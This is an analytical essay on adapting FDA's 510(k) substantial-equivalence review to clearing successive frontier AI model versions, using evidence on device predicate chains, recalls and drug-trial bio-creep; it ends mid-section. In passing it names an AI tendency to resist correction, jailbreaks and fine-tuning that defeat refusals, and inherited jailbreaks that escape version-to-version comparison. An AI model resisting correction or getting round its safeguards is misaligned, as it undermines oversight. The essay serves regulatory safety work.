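# Substantial equivalence as a template for clearing new versions of AI models

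## What would it mean to clear an AI model by comparison with an earlier one?

Most medical devices that need review reach the market in the United States by passing a legal test called substantial equivalence. The maker of a new blood glucose meter, for example, has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates devices, that the meter serves the same purpose as one already on sale and is at least as safe and effective. The maker does not have to prove the meter's safety and effectiveness from scratch. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test a model at length before launch and then, often within months, replace it with a version that may differ slightly or a great deal. A regulator could require the whole assessment again for each new version or, as with devices, clear it on evidence that it is no more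 dangerous than a version that has already passed.

These options rest on two ways of judging a product. A regulator can test it against a safety standard that doesn't refer to other products, as when an inspector checks that a lift can carry a stated load, or compare it with a product the regulator has already accepted. Comparison takes less work because it reuses earlier work, but any mistakes in that earlier work carry over. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's guidance for manufacturers and its own staff, states that reviewers rely in part on FDA's earlier finding about the older device and need more evidence as the differences relevant to safety grow.

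### The 510(k) test

The test is commonly called 510(k), after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires a manufacturer to notify FDA at least 90 days before marketing a new device. The older device in the comparison is called the predicate. Reviewers follow the test's steps in a fixed order.

A 510(k) comparison begins with the predicate, the earlier device, which must be legally on the market. A device can qualify as a predicate because it was on sale before 28 May 1976, because FDA has moved it down from the highest-risk class, or because it was itself cleared through 510(k). The last route lets comparisons form chains, in which small, separately cleared changes can add up to large differences from a distant ancestor. This is called predicate creep. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) points out that public summaries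 list only the immediate predicates.

Next, the two devices must have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose or function. FDA distinguishes this from the indications for use, which name the disease or condition and the patients. A new indication can fit within an existing intended use. For example, a plate for fractures in the shaft of a long bone and a plate for fractures at its ends are both intended to fix broken long bones. But when a manufacturer proposed a device for destroying heart tissue as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, FDA found a new intended use. The treatment needs a far more extensive pattern of lesions and brings risks that the predicate did not raise to the same degree. Only about a tenth of FDA's refusals are based on a new intended use.

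Reviewers then compare the devices' technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source. If these are the same, FDA clears the new device. They seldom match exactly, and Congress did not expect them to. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 memorandum, reproduces a House committee's view that reviewers should read "substantially equivalent" narrowly where safety and effectiveness require it and less narrowly where a difference does not affect them.

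A device that uses different technology from its predicate can still pass if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A "different question" is one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. FDA gives the example of a tool for dissecting embryos. If the predicate cuts mechanically and the new tool cuts with a laser, reviewers have to ask how heat affects an embryo, which did not apply to the predicate because it produced no heat. The new tool is therefore not substantially equivalent, although its purpose is unchanged. A manufacturer cannot avoid this result by citing one predicate for its intended use and another for its technology.

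Reviewers consider the data last. They decide whether the proposed test methods are acceptable and then whether the results show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tests, and FDA's main device office asks for clinical data in fewer than 10 percent of submissions.

A manufacturer whose data fall short can submit more. A device that has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness usually needs another route, which for a high-risk device is premarket approval. There the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro 2014) describes the application as typically involving a clinical trial, an advisory panel and an inspection of the manufacturing site. In fiscal year 2013, FDA issued 2,895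 clearances and only 44 premarket approvals. Congress introduced the comparison with a predicate in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. O'Reilly, who took part in the drafting, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) that the drafters intended it only as a temporary measure.

### How one model version differs from another

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the instructions and software used with them. A model version is one specific release of all this, including the weights, safeguards and default settings. Developers can change a version in many ways, and the product's name is a poor guide to how they changed it.

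A model's weights can change in several ways. Pretraining creates them by training the model to predict the next word or part of a word across a very large body of text, so a new pretraining run produces a new model for any regulatory purpose. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for correct or preferred ones, and this stage produces much of its reasoning style and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is a smaller amount of further training on narrower material, such as legal documents, and customers sometimes do it themselves. In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another to keep much of the ability at a lower running cost. Quantization stores each weight with less numerical precision, which reduces the memory the model needs but introduces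 small rounding errors throughout.

Other changes do not alter the weights. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, in minutes. The developer can also add tools that connect the model to a search engine, a programming environment or a whole computer. Allowing longer reasoning or several attempts raises inference compute, the amount of calculation the model does on a task after training.

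Some changes in a model's capabilities happen outside the developer's control. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warned that users could get stronger capabilities out of a deployed model than its original assessment had found, through their own fine-tuning, prompts and surrounding software. They proposed that developers repeat a lightweight risk assessment about every three months and before any large update, and that outside reviewers be able to examine proposed changes quickly. They admitted in a footnote that "large" still needed a definition.

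### What a full assessment contains

Evaluators describe a model's risks under three headings. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting correction. An affordance is something its tools and setting allow it to do. For example, a model with an internet connection can attack a server that the same weights could not reach when running in isolation. A new version can change in one of these respects without changing in another. Adding a web browser changes the model's affordances even if the weights score the same as before on every test.

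The European Union's Code of Practice contains the fullest public description of an assessment that covers all three. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents it as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities, and thirteen affordances and other sources of risk. Developers who sign the Code identify the serious risks that a model could pose, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

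Most of the work goes into the analysis. Evaluators may use question sets, practical tasks, simulated attacks and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. They also have to elicit the best performance that a determined misuser could get from the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could process and weapons-related tests that allowed five attempts. Evaluators then attack the safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) and by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. Where possible, they also test a version with few or no safeguards. In most cases independent evaluators also run their own tests, and the developer sends a report to the EU's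 AI Office.

Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as a suitable evaluation period for most risks and methods. A month has about 21, so a developer that released a version every month and assessed each one in full would be evaluating almost continuously. It would also need specialists in each field of risk, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to check whether a low score reflects a real limit or a software bug. Uplift studies also need human participants, whom extra computers cannot replace. The work required depends only loosely on the size of the change, since a rewritten paragraph in the system prompt would require the same programme as a new pretraining run. The Code reduces some of this work through a rule for "similarly safe or safer" models.

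### Matching the two

Each part of the 510(k) test has a rough counterpart for AI models. The predicate corresponds to the reference model, which is the previously assessed version.

| 510(k) element | AI counterpart | Where the match strains |
|---|---|---|
| Legally marketed predicate | Reference model that has passed a full assessment | Being on the market is no proof of a full assessment |
| Same intended use | Same users, access, tools and permitted uses | A general-purpose model has no single use |
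| Same technological characteristics | Same weights, safeguards and default settings | Almost any further training changes the weights |
| No different questions of safety and effectiveness | No new capability, propensity or affordance that earlier tests missed | Evaluators may learn of a new capability only by testing for it |
| Data showing the device is at least as safe and effective | Results no worse than the reference model's, within a set margin | Greater capability can mean both more benefit and more danger |
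| Premarket approval if the comparison fails | Full assessment | No settled pass mark exists |

Intended use is the part of substantial equivalence that fits AI models least well. FDA already clears some AI by comparison with earlier devices, and those cases show what the comparison requires. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes software that marks possible nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. Because the software has one job, its maker can test it on patients and hospitals not used in training and measure how many nodules it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Everyone can then agree on what would make a new version worse.

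A general-purpose model has a less definite intended use than most medical devices. The closest comparison in device law is the scalpel, which FDA treats as having a "tool type" use, cutting tissue, that isn't tied to a particular disease. But a scalpel has far fewer uses than a model that writes software, answers medical questions and plans experiments. If the developer describes the intended use as general assistance, every later version will share it, and the requirement that both versions have the same intended use will exclude nothing. If the developer lists particular uses, the list will leave out much of what people do with the model. I think a worse problem is that FDA determines intended use from the labelling the manufacturer proposes, although it can attach limitations when a harmful unlabelled use is reasonably likely. The main reason to review frontier models is the risk of harmful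 uses, such as weapons advice, that no developer will put on the label.

The conditions of use would be a more workable substitute. FDA pays particular attention when a device moves to a new group of patients, from hospital to home, or from occasional to continuous monitoring. Similar changes occur in AI when a model once limited to vetted customers opens to the public, or when a chatbot starts to work unattended on a user's computer. These are changes in affordance, and a reviewer could check many of them from the release documents.

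Device reviewers normally decide whether a change raises different questions of safety before they examine performance data. They can do this because an engineer who hears that a laser has replaced a blade knows to ask about heat. That order is harder to follow for AI models, because a description of a training run supports much weaker predictions. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. If they are right, reviewers would need some open-ended testing before they could decide whether the old tests were still the right ones, so comparison with an earlier model would save less work.

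"At least as safe and effective" also means something different for AI models. Device law weighs probable benefit against probable risk, and a more accurate glucose meter improves that balance. A model that gets better at molecular biology becomes more useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone trying to make a pathogen. A strict rule against any rise in dangerous capability would therefore require full assessment for many of the upgrades that developers most want to sell. Clearance by comparison would remain available for releases that aim to be cheaper, faster or better behaved at about the same level of ability.

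FDA has sorted medical devices by regulation into more than 1,800 generic types, and a clearance places the new device within a type whose risks and controls the agency has already considered. Shapiro, who defends the 510(k) system, counts this as half of what the comparison achieves. Frontier models have no such classification, so clearing one by comparison would depend almost entirely on the assessment of the reference model.

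## What happened when medical devices were cleared in chains?

The predicate in a 510(k) comparison was usually cleared by comparison too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 141 main predicates behind the AI devices that FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024, and 137 of them had also come through 510(k). Finding the last device judged on its own merits means tracing predicates back from one FDA public summary to the next. Several teams have done this for surgical robots, meshes and artificial hips.

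Their work points to five ways a chain can go wrong even if every link looked acceptable. Small differences can add up, a manufacturer can combine features from several predicates, a flaw can pass from one device to its successors, the intended use can broaden, and more and more time can pass since a device in the chain was tested in people. Chains of model versions could have all five problems, and a rule that prevented one would not necessarily prevent the others.

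### Small differences that add up

Pai compared the wording of each device's description and indications for use with its predicate's, on a scale from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The sample included the 2,721 devices that FDA cleared in 2020 and their ancestors, 10,576 devices in all. Average similarity between a device and its predicate barely changed from 2003 to 2020. This is mildly reassuring about FDA's standard for a single clearance, but it doesn't show how much devices can change over a long series of clearances.

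Machines that give patients nitric oxide gas, one family in the same data, show the difference. Eleven later devices cited the same 2006 machine as their predicate. Those filed in 2007 and 2008 scored between 0.70 and 0.83 against it, and those filed from 2009 to 2012 scored between 0.08 and 0.34. One of these later devices then began its own line. Its first successor scored 0.47 against it, and the next two scored 0.97 and 0.96, each against the device just before. A reviewer who saw only those last two steps would have thought the product had hardly changed. The scores are crude because they compare only the wording of two passages of 50 to 100 words each, so a company can lower the score by rewriting its summary without changing the device.

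Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, used a different marker of change, the product code. FDA gives the same code to devices with the same use and technology, so a new code in a chain suggests a substantial change. They traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a robot that surgeons use to operate through small incisions. FDA cleared it in 2009, and its family tree held 50 different devices under 15 product codes. In one branch, instruments for freezing tissue served as predicates for instruments that cut with electric current, which in turn served as predicates for computer-controlled surgical tools. The oldest ancestor they list is a freezing system from 1981. They did not test whether these changes made the robot less safe, and they concede that some changes of code may have been administrative.

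A developer that fine-tunes its model every month could likewise pass each monthly comparison and end the year with a model very different from the one it first assessed.

### Features combined from several predicates

The biggest jump in the da Vinci robot's ancestry came when it combined five branches of the tree in one machine, rather than through slow accumulation. Each branch contained one or two main functions, such as cutting or freezing. Lefkovich and Rothenberg call a product that combines functions this way a "leap" device and the simpler products that lead up to it "step" devices. They warn that a company could seek clearance for step devices mainly to use them as predicates later, but they offer no evidence that any company set out to do so.

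The best-known failure of this kind is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy. Lefkovich and Rothenberg summarise a 2013 study by Ardaugh and colleagues, who traced the hip's predecessors across five decades. The hip combined three features that earlier devices had only had separately. Because each feature had an acceptable history, the hip went on sale without a clinical trial of the combination. It shed particles inside patients and was later recalled.

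Larger samples give some support to the worry about combinations. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) describes a University of Minnesota study of which features of a 510(k) submission are associated with later recalls. Of the 35,176 devices studied, all cleared between 2003 and 2018, 11.4 percent had a recall in one of the two more serious classes by the end of 2020. When the number of predicates cited was one standard deviation higher, the probability of recall was 1.25 percentage points higher. The association is modest and may partly reflect complexity, since complicated devices tend to need more predicates and have more parts that can fail.

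A new version of an AI model might combine the long-range planning of one assessed model with the computer access of another. Neither earlier assessment would have covered a model that can both plan an attack and carry it out.

### Flaws that pass down the chain

Surgical meshes are sheets of material that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, as in hernia repair. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced all 77 meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 through 771 links to 400 different predicates. A typical new mesh cited a single predicate, but a median of 33 ancestors lay behind that predicate, spanning about seven generations. Many lines ended in products on sale before 1976.

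Only three of the 400 predicates were recalled for design or material flaws that had seriously harmed patients. Yet 12 of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry, or 16 percent, descended from at least one of the three, on average about three generations back. The timing explains much of this. Manufacturers typically cited predicates that were about four and a half years old, and the faulty meshes had been on the market for three to five years before their recalls. By then, their makers and other companies could already have based new meshes on them. The three eventually had 24, 13 and 10 descendants. Descent doesn't prove that a later mesh shares the fault, since its maker may have changed the part that failed. Zargar and Carr measured how many products might need checking, not how many were dangerous.

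Two studies in *JAMA* in January 2023 tested whether devices are more likely to be recalled if their predicates were. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) began with 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is FDA's most serious category, for faults with a high probability of causing injury or death. Predicates could be identified for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44 percent) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall. The study then looked at later devices in the chain. Those whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one later themselves (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

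In the other study, a University of Minnesota team found a weaker pattern in a broader sample. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none. Fewer than 1 percent of devices cited that many, so the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 3 to 16 points. The 44 percent figure applies to devices that Kadakia and colleagues selected for having had serious recalls, whereas only about 6 percent of the Minnesota devices cited any predicate with an ongoing recall.

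Neither study can show that the choice of predicate caused the later recall. Some types of product perform dangerous functions and fail often, and a new product of that type will naturally cite an old one. For example, Pai counted eight Class I recalls among insulin pumps, which also had the most complaints of any product type in the sample, but found little similarity in wording between the recalled pumps and those still on sale. A manufacturer with poor quality control may also cite its own earlier product and then repeat its mistakes. Matching on observable features only partly controls for these factors. Even so, a regulator could use a recalled predicate as a warning sign without knowing what caused the later recall.

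Two further results from Minnesota bear on frequent updates. Recalls were somewhat less common where the newest predicate was older, with one standard deviation of extra age associated with a recall rate 0.78 percentage points lower. This may be because time on the market reveals faults, but new predicates are also common in fast-moving fields, which may be riskier anyway. *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls* (McCarty 2023) notes that the researchers found no discernible link between recalls and how far a device's technology differed from its predicate's. The data are noisy, so this null result proves little, but it does not support the idea that the size of the latest change is a good measure of risk.

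A model fine-tuned or distilled from another can inherit an undiscovered jailbreak, and it will then pass the comparison because the reference model has the same weakness. Developers who release versions every few months would produce several generations in the time mesh makers took to produce one.

### Intended use that stretches

AI-enabled devices are the closest thing to a test of substantial equivalence on software that learns from data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 of them, of which 668 were cleared through 510(k). Most are for reading medical images. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the total at about 1,450 and adds that FDA does not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI.

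Many AI devices descend from ordinary software or equipment. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 had a first-generation predicate without AI. In the 2024 data, 50 of the 141 main predicates still had no AI.

*How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (Shrestha, 2026) gives the most detailed count of how far devices' intended uses have moved from those of their predicates. Shrestha screened 1,457 FDA records that his firm, the consultancy Innolitics, had flagged as involving AI. He found 85 devices whose predicate was meant for a different region of the body and 60 that had moved to a different category of use, for instance from measuring a structure to helping diagnose a disease. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it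 has an interest in showing that predicates are flexible. The firm sorted the devices into categories itself, but Shrestha gives the FDA submission numbers, so anyone can check the individual cases.

One clearance can serve as the predicate for several others. Aidoc, which makes software that flags urgent scans for radiologists, started with head scans and used that clearance as the predicate for detecting neck fractures (K190896), free gas in the abdomen (K193298) and rib fractures (K202992). The ultrasound company Clarius moved in sequence from the bladder (K232257) to the prostate (K243853) and then to a nerve in the arm (K250226). Shrestha recommends this method to manufacturers. If a product is too different from its best predicate, he advises them either to accept De Novo review, FDA's route for new kinds of device without a predicate, or to reach the product through two successive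 clearances.

According to Shrestha, however, FDA repeatedly asked for new performance tests on the new part of the body, though not for evidence that patients fared better. Products that made a new kind of claim, such as predicting the course of a disease, had to go through De Novo first. Chains of clearances therefore extended fairly easily to new body parts and types of scan, but not to new types of claim.

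A developer could do the same with a general-purpose model by getting a chat assistant cleared, citing it to clear a coding assistant, and then citing the coding assistant to clear an agent that works unattended on a company's servers.

### The last test in people recedes

Bench tests can show that a mesh is as strong as its predicate, but they can't easily show what it does to a patient over ten years, and a chain may contain no evidence of that. Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes in their network that had more than 100 descendants. Three had summaries that mentioned bench testing, without useful detail. For surgical robots, Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a count by Liebeskind and colleagues in which 19 clearances (7.3 percent) included clinical data and 73 (27.9 percent) included no supporting data. These figures come from public files, and FDA's reviewers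 may have seen more.

The public evidence for AI devices is also thin. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 368 had summaries that reported any part of a study, and only six reported a randomized clinical trial. To see whether this matters for safety, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3 percent. Of the recalls, 109 were for errors of diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

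Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Some companies may have run a study but left it out of the summary. Listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push listed companies to launch faster, but wider sales and better reporting systems could produce the same pattern. The recall count also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it may miss many ordinary corrections.

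*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorization. In the 2024 data, the few predicates that supported more than one new device had a median age of 1.4 years when manufacturers reused them. A new AI device may therefore cite a predicate at about the age when serious faults are still being discovered.

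For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent of a clinical trial is an uplift study with human participants or a long effort by experts to break the safeguards. Each new version cleared on automated tests alone would be one step further removed from the last version tested in either of these ways.

### How often do cleared devices fail?

Most 510(k) devices never have a serious recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices and estimated the risk of a Class I recall over nine years at 0.9 percent for 510(k) devices, compared with 5.8 percent for devices that went through premarket approval. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found an even lower figure in that field, with 11 Class I recalls among 3,194 cleared devices, or 0.3 percent.

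These numbers show that full review does not guarantee safety, but they don't show that comparison is safer, because FDA reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous products. A faulty heart valve is more likely to kill someone than a faulty thermometer. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls, with no major consistent link to the characteristics the researchers examined. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm for either route. Zargar and Carr point out that when a manufacturer finds a flaw in a mesh and stops selling it, the manufacturer often never recalls it.

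Defenders of 510(k) can also point to the work that goes into each comparison. Shapiro argues that a clearance places a device within a known type, with known risks. This argument is strongest for small modifications of familiar products, because engineers already know what to measure. Lefkovich and Rothenberg, although critical of the system, accept that laboratory testing controls small-scale creep in most cases and that a rule against all creep would end innovation through this route. They note that the da Vinci stayed on sale for more than 15 years without a major recall, although their table lists 24 less serious (Class II) recalls for the Si model alone.

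The defence therefore depends on whether the tests measure the property that later causes harm. Laboratory tests are a good guide to the strength of a screw, but the evidence on the ASR XL's separate parts was a poor guide to how the whole device would perform. Evaluators of frontier models are more often in a situation like the ASR XL's, because they have much less experience of which test results predict harm in use.

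### FDA's attempts to improve the choice of predicates

FDA has tried for more than a decade to tighten the choice of predicate. In August 2010 its staff recommended ending the use of split predicates, one for the intended use and another for the technology. Medtech Insight's *510(k) Report* records that this was the only one of 55 recommendations that the agency dropped outright, over semantics. FDA later banned split predicates, but the ban has limited reach because most of the leap devices that Lefkovich and Rothenberg identified relied on several ordinary predicates instead.

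The agency has also opened a route that depends less on predicates. Medtech Insight's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* describes this "Safety and Performance Based Pathway", in which a manufacturer can meet agreed technical standards instead of comparing its product directly with an older one. The pathway suits products that engineers understand well enough to write such standards.

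In September 2023 FDA issued three draft guidances on 510(k), which its device centre, CDRH, explained in a public webinar, *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023). One of them, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, asks manufacturers to prefer predicates that FDA cleared using well-established test methods and that have met or exceeded expectations for safety and performance. It also asks them to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems in use or design, or with a design-related recall. The other two drafts cover clinical data and implants. If manufacturers followed the advice on predicates, it would mainly reduce inherited flaws. It would do little about the accumulation of small changes, because a predicate with a clean record can still be ten small changes removed from the last device that was thoroughly tested.

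The advice would not bind anyone even in final form, and it has progressed slowly. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agenda for the year to September 2026, lists all three documents under the heading "Under Construction". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* explains that documents on this list are on neither of the agency's two priority lists, and that the agency will develop them as resources permit. The same page commits FDA to act on 80 percent of drafts within three years of the end of public comment, and on all of them within five. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime, a first draft on generative AI, and final guidance on surgical robots. The surgical robot draft appeared only in September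 2026, as Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 17 years after FDA cleared the da Vinci Si.

Lee and colleagues propose instead that clearances lapse unless the manufacturer produces confirmatory data. Tinglong Dai, one of the team, suggested to MedTech Dive that FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if no public clinical data or proof of real-world effectiveness had appeared. Five years would be far too long for frontier models, since a developer could replace a model many times before the first clearance expired.

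## How does drift add up when each version is compared only with the last?

Surgical robots and nitric oxide machines changed a great deal through steps that each looked small. Part of the reason is that small changes add up, as they can for any product that a regulator compares only with its predecessor. Two tests of the same model seldom give identical scores, so a workable comparison has to allow a new version to do somewhat worse. Statisticians call the largest allowed worsening the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is *e*, each version may be worse than the one before by up to *e*, and after *n* updates the latest may be worse than the first by up to *n* × *e*.

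Suppose a model refuses 97 percent of hazardous requests, such as requests for help making a toxin. A regulator compares each monthly version with the previous one and allows the refusal rate to fall by up to one percentage point. If the rate falls by a full point each month, every version passes, and the twelfth update refuses 85 percent. Every reviewer has applied the rule correctly, but the model now answers 15 of every 100 hazardous requests, up from 3.

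Twelve points is the worst case. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate by one point, the changes would partly cancel, and the typical net change after twelve updates would be about 3.5 points (the square root of 12) in either direction. Drift comes near the worst case only when the updates keep moving the rate in the same direction, as they would if a developer relaxed its model's refusals slightly each month because customers complained about them.

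Test errors add up as well. Suppose a developer submits twenty updates that are all worse than the margin allows, and the test wrongly passes 5 percent of such updates. If the errors are independent, the chance that the test stops all twenty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent. Evaluators who reuse the same questions will make correlated errors, which lowers the chance of at least one wrong approval but means that a flaw the questions miss once can keep being missed. A wrong approval also does lasting damage, because the bad version becomes the reference model for the next comparison.

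### Bio-creep in drug trials

Non-inferiority drug trials have the same problem. When a standard treatment prevents deaths, doctors cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so researchers test whether a new drug is unacceptably worse than the standard one. The new drug may be slightly less effective but safer or easier to take. After approval, it can serve as the standard in the next trial. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, warned that this process, which statisticians call bio-creep, could bring ineffective drugs onto the market after two or three generations of trials with generous margins for lost effectiveness.

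A generous margin can let a worse drug pass. In Fleming's antibiotic example, the standard drug cures 80 percent of patients, the margin is 15 points and the trial has 300 patients. A new drug can pass with an observed cure rate 5.9 points below the standard's. If its true cure rate is 10 points lower, so that 30 percent of patients stay ill instead of 20, it still has an 18 percent chance of passing.

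He also describes a real chain, in antifungal drugs for patients who have a fever and too few white blood cells. The first drug, amphotericin B deoxycholate, was approved in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A reformulated version then matched its success rate of 49 percent. A third drug, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7 percent of patients, compared with 30.1 percent for the reformulated version. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee found this evidence inadequate. Fleming notes that with an allowed margin of 15 or 20 percentage points, voriconazole could have passed and become the standard for a fourth drug.

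A non-inferiority test shows that a new product is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, which does not mean it is at least as good. A large enough trial can establish that a drug is worse than the standard, but by less than the margin. A regulator that borrowed the 510(k) phrase "at least as safe and effective" and tested it with a margin would sometimes clear model versions that the data showed to be worse.

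How often bio-creep occurs depends on the setting. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials, one against a placebo and ten against an approved drug, and ran each kind of chain 1,000 times. When a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial and the analysis properly accounted for uncertainty, at most 6 percent of chains ever led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The figure rose to as much as 16 percent when the share of patients who could respond to the drugs fell steadily over the series. Chains that led to the approval of an ineffective drug tended to begin with an overestimate of the first drug's effect.

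The low figure is less reassuring for AI, where developers usually build the next version from the current one. In these simulations, a newly approved drug replaced the comparator only if its estimated effect was higher, and most of the runs drew new drugs from a fixed population. Everson-Stewart and Emerson came closer to the AI situation when they centred the effects of new drugs slightly below the current standard's. In one setting, where the share of responsive patients was also falling, this raised the proportion of chains that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23 percent.

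Comparison can also fail when neither product works. Fleming gives the example of the antibiotic vancomycin after resistant bacteria have spread. A new antibiotic could match it in a trial because neither drug cures the patients. Similarly, a comparison between model versions misses a jailbreak that the new version inherited, because it works on both.

*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns that bio-creep can also occur when companies test each generation of coronary stents or heart valves only against the last. Trials of these products often had relative margins above 1.5, which would allow an event rate more than 50% higher than the older device's.

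### A model of repeated software updates

A software company can propose an update every month, whereas a new drug takes years to develop. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) analyzes what happens when a maker of diagnostic software keeps proposing updates and an automatic policy decides which to approve. At each time step, the maker proposes a new model, which may be better or worse than the current one, and new patient data arrive. The policy tests the candidate models on those data, and doctors use the most recently approved version.

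Feng and colleagues score the software on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it is no worse than the reference by more than the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Write *m*ₖ for the score on measure *k* and *ε*ₖ for its margin. Replacing version *f* with version *g* is acceptable if

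*m*ₖ(*g*) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε*ₖ for every *k*, and *m*ₖ(*g*) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one *k*.

They draw an arrow from *f* to *g* wherever this holds and call the result the acceptability graph. An arrow from *f* to *g* and another from *g* to *h* do not guarantee one from *f* to *h*. For example, suppose a version scores 80 percent on both sensitivity and specificity, and the margin is 5 points. One update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, which gives 77.5 and 81.25. The next loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 of sensitivity, so both scores become 78.75. Each step is acceptable, but the product is now worse than the original on both measures. A margin of zero would prevent this, but it would also block any update that lost a little on one measure to gain a lot on the other.

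Two simple policies differ only in which version they compare each proposal with. The Baseline policy uses the first approved version, and the Reset policy uses the currently approved version, as in a chain of predecessor comparisons. Both run each test at the usual 5 percent error level, without adjusting for the number of earlier tests.

Feng and colleagues then define an error rate for the whole series. They call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to *any* version approved before it, so a slow decline counts as an error even when the new version is acceptable relative to the last one. The Bad Approval Count is the expected number of bad approvals in the most recent *W* time steps.

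To keep this count low, a third policy requires each proposal to pass against every earlier approved version. Testing starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal can get through only by passing a comparison that it ought to fail. Because the order is fixed, the policy can run each test at the same level without inflating the overall error. Each new proposal uses part of a fixed allowance for error, and the policy recovers that part when the proposal's tests drop out of the window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 steps. An endless window would give stronger protection, but the allowance would run down until the policy could approve almost nothing.

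A limit on the count can be needlessly strict for a maker whose product keeps improving, so a fourth policy rewards demonstrated progress. It uses benchmarks, which are approved versions that have also tested as superior to the previous benchmark. The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios are:

- bad approval ratio = bad approvals ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)
- bad benchmark ratio = benchmarks that are not truly superior ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)

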